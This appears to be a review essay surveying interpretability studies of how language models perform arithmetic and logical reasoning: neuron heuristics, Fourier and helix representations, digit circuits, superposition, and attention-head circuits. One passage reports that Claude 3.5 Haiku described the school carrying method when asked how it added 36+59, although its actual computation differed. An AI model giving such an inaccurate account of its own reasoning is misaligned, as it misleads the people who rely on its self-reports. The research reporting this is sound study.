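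In a second test, they took a single calculation and removed neurons whose rules fitted it. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. The result held in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, so the labels predict which neurons a calculation depends on. However, part of the effect follows from the labelling, because neurons labelled for the answer's range or digits were given those labels partly for promoting the right answer, so removing them should lower that answer's score.

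The second test also fits two results on single neurons from other studies. Yu and Ananiadou had to select a new set of late neurons for each problem, and Li and Subramani found that few important neurons recurred across examples of the same task. If the model solves each sum using the rules that fit it, the important neurons should change from one sum to the next.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the rules had replaced an earlier method during training. They examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the first at which it did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each stage, neurons that kept their rule until the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the problem brought accuracy close to zero throughout, which gives no sign of an older method.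 But Pythia is a poor model for this test, since even the final version got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

### Why the model makes mistakes

With numbers up to 300, Llama-3-8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right. A correct implementation of column addition would get every sum right. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. Too few rules might apply to a calculation, or the rules that apply might give the right answer too little support.

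They compared 50 calculations that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more fitting neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on the wrong ones, which favours the second. This evidence is weak because the sample and the difference are both small, and it doesn't show that a larger contribution would have corrected the answers.

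Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, ran a more direct test by changing the neurons' activations. They used patching to select 320 neurons in the later layers of Llama-3-8B. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%. When they zeroed 320 random neurons instead, accuracy was 92.1%.

They then tried to change one digit of the answer, for example to make the model complete "120 + 16 =" with 137 instead of 136. They trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the answer from the 320 activations, and used its weights to rank the neurons by their importance for each digit. To turn a final 6 into a 7, they set the 50 most important neurons for 6 to zero and the 50 most important neurons for 7 to their average activation on sums ending in 7. Such changes succeeded in 81.4% of cases for the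 ones digit and 68.1% for the tens digit, but only 39.0% for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons of each kind.

This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because damage alone would rarely produce the intended digit. The same method corrected 213 of the 388 sums where the model had got the ones digit wrong. Changing these neurons can therefore often fix an error, but only if someone already knows the right digit.

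The control varied across digits and models. Changing a final 0 into a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it into a 4 worked only 29.9%. Du and colleagues suggest that distant digits may be harder to exchange because the model arranges numbers along a helix, as *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes. Other models were harder to control, with average success rates for the ones digit of 49.4% in Llama-3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama-3-70B.

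Du and colleagues also applied the earlier labelling method to their 320 neurons, and only 66 of them, about 20%, matched a rule. They used only rules about a single digit of the answer and left out ranges, remainders and everything about the operands, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier figure of 91%. The result shows that a neuron can help determine a digit without being most active on answers that contain it. Their classifier could use such neurons because it combined all 320 activations.

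*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that transformers use separate circuits for different digit positions in simple arithmetic, a more organised structure than a loose collection of rules.

### A rough size and a last digit

Anthropic's researchers found a similar separation in 2025 when they made an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In one of the graph's two main paths, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a final 6 and a final 9 lead to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. If the estimate is accurate to within about 5, the answer lies between 87 and 97, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

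The model can therefore get the tens digit right without carrying a 1 from the ones column. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. The same features were active when it produced that 95, so its explanation did not match the computation in the graph.

The graph describes an approximation of the model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the model itself. When they reversed the activation of the features for a final 6, the last-digit path weakened, most of the rough-size path stayed intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 produced 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The interventions support two separable paths better than they explain which digit appears when one path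 fails.

Many of these features resemble the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons. The features and neurons both respond to ranges and last digits, and few of the features represent the complete answer before the last layers. But the features are directions that a second network learned, not the model's own neurons. The graph shows how one feature leads to another on a single prompt, while the bag of heuristics is an unordered list of rules tested on many prompts. Anthropic's researchers grouped related features by hand. Their method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain how the heads select the numbers.

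The order matters because a simple neuron can't recognise a sum in one step. Its input is an amount that depends on the first number plus an amount that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its input must also be positive for at least one of the other two, so it also fires on a sum of 4 or 6. (Llama 3's neurons are less restricted, because their activation is the product of two such inputs.) In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the step in between is provided by features for particular combinations, such as a final 6 with a final 9, which Anthropic's researchers call "lookup table" features.

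These features are also active outside ordinary sums. The one for 6 and 9 fired in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### The same sums as symbols, code and words

Naganna and colleagues asked whether arithmetic neurons generalise in this way too. They gave three base models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. The format greatly affected accuracy on multiplication.

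| Multiplication (accuracy, %) | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |

A model might do badly in one format because it uses different neurons there, or because the same neurons receive worse information. Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each format and operation, first with attribution patching and then with exact patching. They then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and declined as they added lower-ranked ones, so the most important neurons were the most likely to be shared.

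The keep-only test kept some neurons in each late layer and replaced the rest with averages. Keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought Llama-3-8B close to its full performance on addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division recovered more gradually. The knockout test replaced only the shared neurons, and performance fell quickly. Replacing an equally large random set had little effect. The two smaller models followed the same pattern.

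Finally, they took calculations that a model got right when written as code or as a word problem but wrong when written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of Llama-3-8B's failures on addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

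| Llama-3-8B | Failures corrected from code (%) | Failures corrected from word problems (%) | Shared neurons with the same labels in all formats (%) | Same labels expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Over 97 | Over 97 | 53.9 | 5.2 |
| Subtraction | Over 97 | Over 97 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| Multiplication | 80 to 85 | 80 to 85 | 20.1 | 2.4 |
| Division | Variable | About 90 | 24.8 | 2.1 |

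Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come mostly from the state of shared neurons, not from a separate circuit. The transfer supports this, but it doesn't show what caused the bad state. By the last token of a successful run, late neurons already contain much of the answer, so copying them can repair a failure that began earlier, perhaps in how the operands were delivered. Mamidanna and colleagues' sparse route for delivering operands worked on symbols but almost never on word problems or code, so the model may well deliver operands differently across formats but use the same neurons to produce the answer.

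The keep-only and knockout tests could not detect such differences because they left attention and the earlier layers intact. Naganna and colleagues also identified the neurons only from calculations that the models answered correctly, so the shared set could be missing neurons that cause errors in one format or that matter mainly when the model fails.

The neurons' rules varied more across formats than their importance did. Naganna and colleagues applied the labelling method of Nikankin and colleagues in each format, and on average only 30.6% of the labelled shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same labels in all three. This is far above chance, and most of the others kept some of their labels. On average, 75% of the labels a neuron received in either of two formats appeared in both.

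But these labels were broad families such as "range of the answer", so a neuron that responded to answers from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 240 to 270 in code would count as a perfect match. Many shared neurons received no label, including 190 of the 784 for addition and 344 of the 768 for division. The evidence that the formats share important neurons is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that each neuron follows the same rule in every format.

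## Numbers as waves and helices across many neurons, from 2024

A neuron that fires on sums ending in 5 seems to follow its own small rule, but its activity could also reflect a pattern spread across many neurons. In 2024, while Nikankin and colleagues described the bag of heuristics, other researchers reported that language models represent a number partly as positions on circles, much as small networks trained on modular addition do. This account needs an explanation of how circles help a model with ordinary addition, such as 15 + 93.

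### Long waves for size, short waves for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (48 layers, about 1.5 billion parameters) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. They used the logit lens to read its predictions at intermediate layers, and found that between layers 20 and 30 these were seldom correct but often within 10 of the answer.

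The researchers next examined how each attention block and MLP changed the scores of all the possible answers. On 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, while others favoured numbers near 108. A Fourier transform separates these effects by rewriting the list of scores as a sum of waves:

$$s(n) = \sum_k A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{520} - \theta_k\right).$$

Wave $k$ repeats every $520/k$ numbers, $A_k$ is its height and $\theta_k$ sets where it peaks. The short waves were negligible, apart from a few with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues call these sparse waves "Fourier features".

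Long and short waves complement each other. A wave with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 gives 107 a score more than 99.9% as high, so it can indicate the rough size of the answer but not the last digit. A wave with a period of 2 separates 108 from 107 but not from 8 or 300. Anthropic's researchers later found the same division between rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To test whether the model uses the waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the short ones (periods of up to about 10) or the long ones from the outputs of the attention blocks, the MLPs or both.

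| Filtered outputs in GPT-2-XL (accuracy, %; intact model 99.7) | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The model's errors are also consistent with this account. When the long waves were removed from the MLPs, its answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing the short waves from the attention blocks led to errors of less than 6.

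The short waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy, developed no short waves and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54.0% from scratch, but when they gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. Those embeddings already contain waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as do those of several other pretrained models.

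Zhou and colleagues could examine only the answers of closed models. All of GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's errors on these additions were multiples of 10, as were 87% of the errors made by Google's PaLM-2. A model with precise short waves and imprecise long ones would make such errors, but so would a model that used the school method and failed to carry.

### One number on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and Tegmark, combines the waves into a single shape. In GPT-J, the strongest direction of variation among the vectors for 0 to 99 is close to a straight line, and the vectors also vary periodically. A line plus a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark used one line and four circles, with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and modelled the vector for a number $a$ as

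$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad B(a) = \Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big].$$

$B(a)$ contains nine coordinates, and the matrix $C$, fitted by linear regression, maps them into the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions.

With only the periods 10 and 100, a number has five coordinates, which are its value and a cosine and sine for each period. On the circle with period 10, 36 is 3.6 turns, which ends at 216 degrees, where the cosine is −0.81 and the sine is −0.59. On the circle with period 100, it is 0.36 of a turn, or about 130 degrees. Its coordinates are therefore (36, −0.81, −0.59, −0.64, 0.77).

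| Number | Line | Circle with period 10 | Circle with period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.64, 0.77) |
| 59 | 59 | (0.81, −0.59) | (−0.84, −0.54) |
| 95 | 95 | (−1.00, 0.00) | (0.95, −0.31) |
| 85 | 85 | (−1.00, 0.00) | (0.59, −0.81) |
| 96 | 96 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.97, −0.25) |

To add 59 to 36, a model would move 59 units along the line and turn each circle by the angle for 59. On the first circle, 216 + 324 = 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees and is shared by every number ending in 5. On the second circle, the turn ends at the position of 95 without a separate step for the carried 1. The numbers 95 and 96 are very close together on the second circle but clearly separated on the first.

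That separation may explain the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and tried to add using only positions on the line. The line fitted almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but this method gave the right sum less than 20% of the time for answers up to 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A small error in position on a line of that length is enough for one number to be mistaken for the next.

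A helix spans several directions, so it isn't a feature in the narrow sense of a single direction. A 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argued that most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, as long as the features still combined linearly.

### Does the model use the helix?

Because a good fit does not show that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching the fitted helix into GPT-J. They changed the first number in a sum from $a$ to another number, replaced the new number's vector with the helix's nine-coordinate approximation for $a$, and measured how much the score of the original sum's answer rose. They compared this with patching in the real vector for $a$, only its nine strongest principal components, or a polynomial fit with as many terms as the helix.

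| Task (largest rise in the right answer's score, any layer) | Real vector | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

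For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves most of the information the model uses. On whole-number division it does no better than the polynomial, so GPT-J's vectors must contain something else that the model uses there. Overfitting is unlikely, because a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix's directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

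Even in GPT-J, the helix describes numbers imperfectly. Values along the strongest direction of variation jump at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers are arranged separately. The period of 2 also disappeared from the initial Fourier analysis when it covered 361 numbers instead of 360, although the patching experiments supported including that period.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds using the same clock algorithm as the modular networks. They sorted its 20 most important attention heads by function. Eleven, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build a helix for $a + b$, to which four heads with mixed functions also contribute, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. The remaining five heads mostly attend to the last token and pass on what earlier MLPs have put there. If GPT-2-XL has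 such heads, they could explain why its attention blocks seemed to handle remainders, because a head can add a short wave to the output without having computed the remainder.

GPT-J got 80% of the prompts right when about 1% of its neurons were kept and the rest were replaced with averages. The inputs to the kept neurons varied periodically with $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, with the same four periods. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of the neurons' performance.

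Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the MLPs multiply sines and cosines, as the formulas for adding angles require, but they could not isolate this computation in the model. Finding a helix for $a + b$ at the last token doesn't show that the computation happens. If GPT-J represents every number as a helix, it will represent the answer as one whether it gets there by rotation, by a bag of rules or by memory. The experiments provide much stronger evidence for the form of the inputs and the result than for the clock algorithm.

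When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final stage, where a strong wave with a period of 10 also favours the numbers 10 above and below the answer. If the model were failing to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they weren't.

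Pythia-6.9B gave similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix fitted the operands well, but the helix for the sum had a weaker effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the Llama model probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its neurons multiply two terms.

### Separate neurons for separate digits

*Modular Arithmetic*, by Baeumel and colleagues, proposes that separate groups of neurons handle each digit position. To solve 347 + 231, one group would handle 7 + 1, another 4 + 3 and a third 3 + 2. The tokeniser cannot explain this separation in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, because 347 is a single token in both.

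Baeumel and colleagues selected the neurons with a Fisher score, which is high when a neuron responds similarly to sums with the same pair of digits in one position and differently to sums with other pairs. A neuron for the units should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, since both add 7 and 1 in the units position. They then copied the activations of one group of neurons from a source sum into a base sum. If the source is 261 + 512 = 773 and the base is 347 + 231 = 578, copying the units group should produce 573.

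| Additions where the swap produced the intended answer (%) | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |

A random disturbance would hardly ever change one digit to a chosen value without changing the other two, so even the lower rates are evidence of some separation. But the groups are not small. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them on average. The rates also come from whichever selection threshold worked best for each group, which biases them upward.

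Gemma 2 9B writes its answers one digit at a time, and its neurons reflect this. Just before the model wrote the hundreds digit, most neurons in its later layers responded to that digit, some in layers 28 to 31 responded to the tens digit, and none passed the threshold for the units digit.

The sums used to find the groups involved no carrying. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, into 347 + 231, Llama 3 8B favoured 572 over 582. The units group therefore supplies the last digit without adding 1 to the tens. Baeumel and colleagues infer that the model handles carrying elsewhere.

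### One code or several

The accounts overlap and can describe the same neuron in different ways. For example, suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(n-5)/10) - 0.9$, where $n$ is the sum. The input is 0.1 when $n$ ends in 5, about −0.09 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for other digits, so with ReLU the neuron fires only on sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues' method would label this a last-digit rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who examined the inputs before the nonlinear function, would find a wave with a period of 10. Baeumel and colleagues would probably put the neuron in the units group. Similarly, a neuron that fires on a range of answers can get its input from the linear component or from a wave with a long period.

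Baeumel and colleagues looked for this overlap in the highest-scoring neurons of each group in Llama 3 8B. Neuron 136 in layer 19, from the units group, responded to even results. Neuron 2705 in layer 23, from the hundreds group, responded to results from 900 to 999. They suggest that such rules are fragments of digit circuits, but they inspected only a small sample of neurons, and did so by eye.

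Each account still makes predictions that the others don't. If numbers lie on a helix, a number left out of the fit should land between its neighbours. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle with a period of 100 to GPT-J's numbers, leaving out those ending in 3, and those numbers fell roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95. An unordered list of rules doesn't predict this. The rules do predict which sums will fail when a researcher removes particular neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues confirmed this for most rules. They also found neurons that the helix doesn't explain, such as one for differences divisible by 8, since the helix has no period of 8. That neuron doesn't fit a single-digit group either, because divisibility by 8 depends on a number's last three digits.

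The digit account predicts that one digit can change without the others, and the swaps show that this is often possible. The result is also compatible with a helix if different neurons read its different circles. Carrying could distinguish the two accounts better, because rotation around the circle with a period of 100 includes the carry automatically, while separate digit groups need another mechanism for it. Copying the units group doesn't show which account is right, because the neurons for the tens still came from a sum without a carry.

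A more direct experiment would rotate only the period-10 circle by a tenth of a turn at the last token in Llama 3 8B. The last digit of the answer should then rise by 1, and neurons labelled "ends in 5" should respond to sums that actually end in 4. The best evidence for the helix comes from GPT-J, while the best evidence for digit groups comes from Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between models.

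### Superposition

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to describe a model by its neurons or by shapes that extend across them, and the dispute concerns much more than numbers. Anthropic (2023) judged neurons a poor unit for human understanding because many are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

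The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons packs them into overlapping directions. Two neurons can represent three features if the features point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. When the first two are active together, the dot product for each is only 0.5. The packing works if features rarely occur together, but neither neuron stands for a single feature. If large models work like this, the "number neurons" of earlier studies might be accidents of the packing, and researchers would do better to study learned features, such as those found by sparse autoencoders.

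Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, who had helped to find the classic examples of superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread them.

Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. On this view, much of the apparent mixing of functions arises because a neuron gradually comes to respond to related cases. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.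 After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100% were.

Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and notes that its percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Critics went further, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*: Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

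Goodfire's companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues, reported more measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. A second model, given written descriptions of neurons, could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, though, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject.

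A small share of a model's neurons can still be many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

In November, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This isn't directly comparable to Cammarata's 90%, which counts poles rather than individual cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related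 to the fact. Information can therefore be spread over many neurons that are each readable, which is also how the rules and the helix could coexist.

The results of Cammarata and of Shone and Dunlap make it more plausible that neurons for numbers or operators have describable roles, though neither set of main figures reports such neurons separately. It is especially hard to say what counts as one role in arithmetic. For example, the neuron for differences divisible by 8 has one role if "multiple of 8" is a single concept, but several if each number it promotes is a separate concept.

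## Heads for implication and Boolean rules, from 2024

In logic problems, unlike in most arithmetic, the right answer is often already in the prompt, and the hard part is selecting it. Researchers have found attention heads that do much of this selecting, but they have less evidence about how models tell "and" from "or".

### From the question to the right fact

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied problems with two rules, only one of which matters. For example:

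- Rules: P or Q implies R, and S implies T.
- Facts: P is true, Q is false and S is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of R?

After seeing a few solved examples, the model writes a short proof: P is true, P or Q implies R, so R is true. Hong and colleagues focused on the first letter of the proof, because the model must find both the right rule and the right fact before writing "P". When a model failed on a rule with "or", it always got this letter wrong.

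They paired each problem with a copy that asks about T instead of R, so that the proof should start with S. Patching single heads between the two runs led them to 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B, which they sorted into four families. The strongest head in each family illustrates the route:

1. At the R in the question, head 19.11 attends to the R at the end of "P or Q implies R". This locates the rule.
2. At the colon just before the answer, head 23.6 attends to the R in the question and moves the information about the rule to the colon.
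3. Also at the colon, head 26.12 attends mostly to the relevant fact, "P is true".
4. Head 30.9 then attends to the letter P itself, which becomes the answer.

Patching the heads' query, key and value vectors separately supported these roles. The query vectors mattered for the heads that locate the rule, process the facts or decide, so where these heads attend depends on the question. Only the value vectors mattered for the heads that move the information, which means they attend to the same place whatever the question is and copy what earlier heads have stored there.

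Head 19.11 put more than 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the correct rule, and head 30.9 put about 80% on the correct letter. Hong and colleagues excluded the solved examples at the start of the prompt when they calculated these shares. This presumably also excludes any attention sink on the first token, so the raw weights could be much smaller.

Of the MLPs, only the first had much effect, whereas in arithmetic the late MLPs supply the result. This is probably because heads can copy a P from the prompt, while the sum in an arithmetic problem isn't there to copy.

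### How well the four families hold up

To test whether the 13 heads were sufficient, Hong and colleagues ran the model on the question about R but froze every other head's output at its value from the question about T. They then removed one family of heads at a time from the circuit. In the table, 1 means the model prefers the correct letter as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means it prefers the other letter just as strongly.

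| Heads that process the real question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except those that locate the rule | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except those that move the information | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except those that process facts | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except those that decide | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The circuit therefore needs all four families. The intact model might still work without one of them, because this test freezes any backup heads along with everything else. The frozen heads' outputs also come from a prompt with the same rules and facts, so they can supply information that doesn't depend on the question, such as the word "or". The test shows only that the 13 heads are sufficient for switching from one rule to the other when the question changes.

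Hong and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they swapped the order of the two rules. This leaves the answer the same, but a head that finds a rule by its location should go wrong if it receives key vectors from the swapped prompt. The heads most affected were largely those that locate the rule. In the second test, they exchanged the truth values of P and Q, which changes the first letter of the proof to Q. In Mistral-7B, patching the key vectors at the facts had a clear effect for only one group of heads, which included two that process facts. The deciding heads responded only to changes in their query vectors at the colon. This suggests that they rely on what the fact-processing heads have brought to the colon rather than reading the truth values themselves.

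When both models wrote out the rule itself, they also reused the heads that locate the rule and the heads that decide. Small three-layer transformers trained only on this task solved it almost perfectly, but their components were less clearly specialised, and they had a partial answer before the last layer. The four families are therefore one way to solve the problem, and training on the task alone doesn't necessarily produce them.

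Syllogisms also require a model to choose between terms in the prompt. After "All poets are dreamers. All dreamers are restless. Therefore, all poets are", the valid conclusion is "restless", but a model that merely repeated the earlier phrase would write "dreamers", the middle term, which links the premises. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas report a sufficient and necessary circuit that involves suppressing the middle term. The model thus selects the conclusion partly by ruling out a wrong term, much as some heads in GPT-2 small reduce later heads' attention to "John".

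### Eleven rules in four models

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers many more kinds of formula. The prompts give facts and an expression, such as "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where ¬ means "not", and the model has to answer True or False immediately. The expressions illustrate 11 rules of Boolean algebra, including double negation and De Morgan's laws. In two-hop problems, the model has to work out an intermediate variable, such as C from "C is A and B", before it can evaluate "C or D".

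Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs of prompts with opposite answers. For most of the analysis, they kept only the pairs in which a model answered both prompts correctly. When the prompts gave the facts first, this left about three quarters of the pairs for the Qwen3 models and little more than a third for the other two.

They began by removing information from the facts, the expression or the query, one part at a time. At each layer, they replaced the attention and MLP outputs at that part with an average over the whole prompt. Removing information from the facts mattered most in early layers, from the expression in middle layers and from the query in late layers. The same order appeared in all four models, and it held when the expression came before the facts. The stages overlap, since a few early layers mattered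 for all three parts.

They then patched the residual stream one token at a time. When the facts came first, the truth values mattered most in early layers, the last token of the expression in middle layers, and the last token of the query in late layers. Information therefore seems to collect at boundary tokens. Later studies also examined these tokens in written reasoning.

Patching the truth values still had an effect in late layers, after this information had moved on, and the effect was larger for kinds of problem that the model found harder. Its correlation with difficulty averaged 0.45 across the four models and two prompt orders. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model goes back to the facts when it can't carry everything it needs forward in one pass.

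### Splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues then sorted the heads whose removal most hurt performance into three types. Splitting heads attend to commas and are most common in early layers. Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, attend within one part of the prompt and gather its information at the last token. Fact-retrieval heads, mostly in middle and late layers, attend from the expression or the query back to "True" and "False".

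A formula assigned these roles from six statistics of each head's attention. For splitting heads, it was

$$\text{score} = b + 0.15\,(t - i) + 0.10\,(s - f) - 0.08\,e .$$

Here $b$ measures attention to boundaries, $i$ attention within a clause and $f$ attention to truth values. The other variables measure how much attention the top token gets ($t$), how widely attention is spread ($e$) and how stable the pattern is ($s$). The formulas for transmission and fact retrieval are similar, but led by $i$ and $f$ respectively. A head with $b = 2$, $f = 1$ and 0 for everything else scores 1.9 for splitting, 0.7 for fact retrieval and −0.5 for transmission, so the program classifies it as a splitting head.

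Every head that reached this stage was assigned the role with the highest score, however poorly that role fitted. In Qwen3-8B, with the facts first, this gave 66 splitting, 129 transmission and 175 fact-retrieval heads, together almost a third of the model's heads. None of the six statistics measures what a head copies. This matters most for the splitting heads, because commas can act as attention sinks, so a head that attends to a comma may be inactive rather than marking where a clause ends.

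Ablation provides some evidence about this. Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of the strongest heads in each role with their averages and measured the change in the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. For Qwen3-14B with the facts first, the changes were:

| Heads removed per role | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | All three roles | Random heads without a role |
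|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.39 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.81 | +0.04 |

Removing splitting heads did less damage than removing the other specialised types but more than removing random heads, so at least some of them contribute. Chen and colleagues state that fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads in Qwen3, however many are removed, but in this model that is true only when 32 or 64 heads are removed.

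The random heads are a weak control because Chen and colleagues drew them from outside the group already selected for doing damage when removed, so some difference between the two groups was to be expected. The differences between roles are more informative, but they were clear only in the Qwen3 models. In Llama-3.1, removing just eight heads of any role lowered accuracy to about the same floor. However, with the facts first, the intact model had only 60.2% accuracy on this test, not far above guessing, so there was little room for the roles to differ. In Mistral, removing random heads also did serious damage, so it is hard to attribute the effect of the other ablations to the heads' roles.

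### Why the operators seemed not to matter

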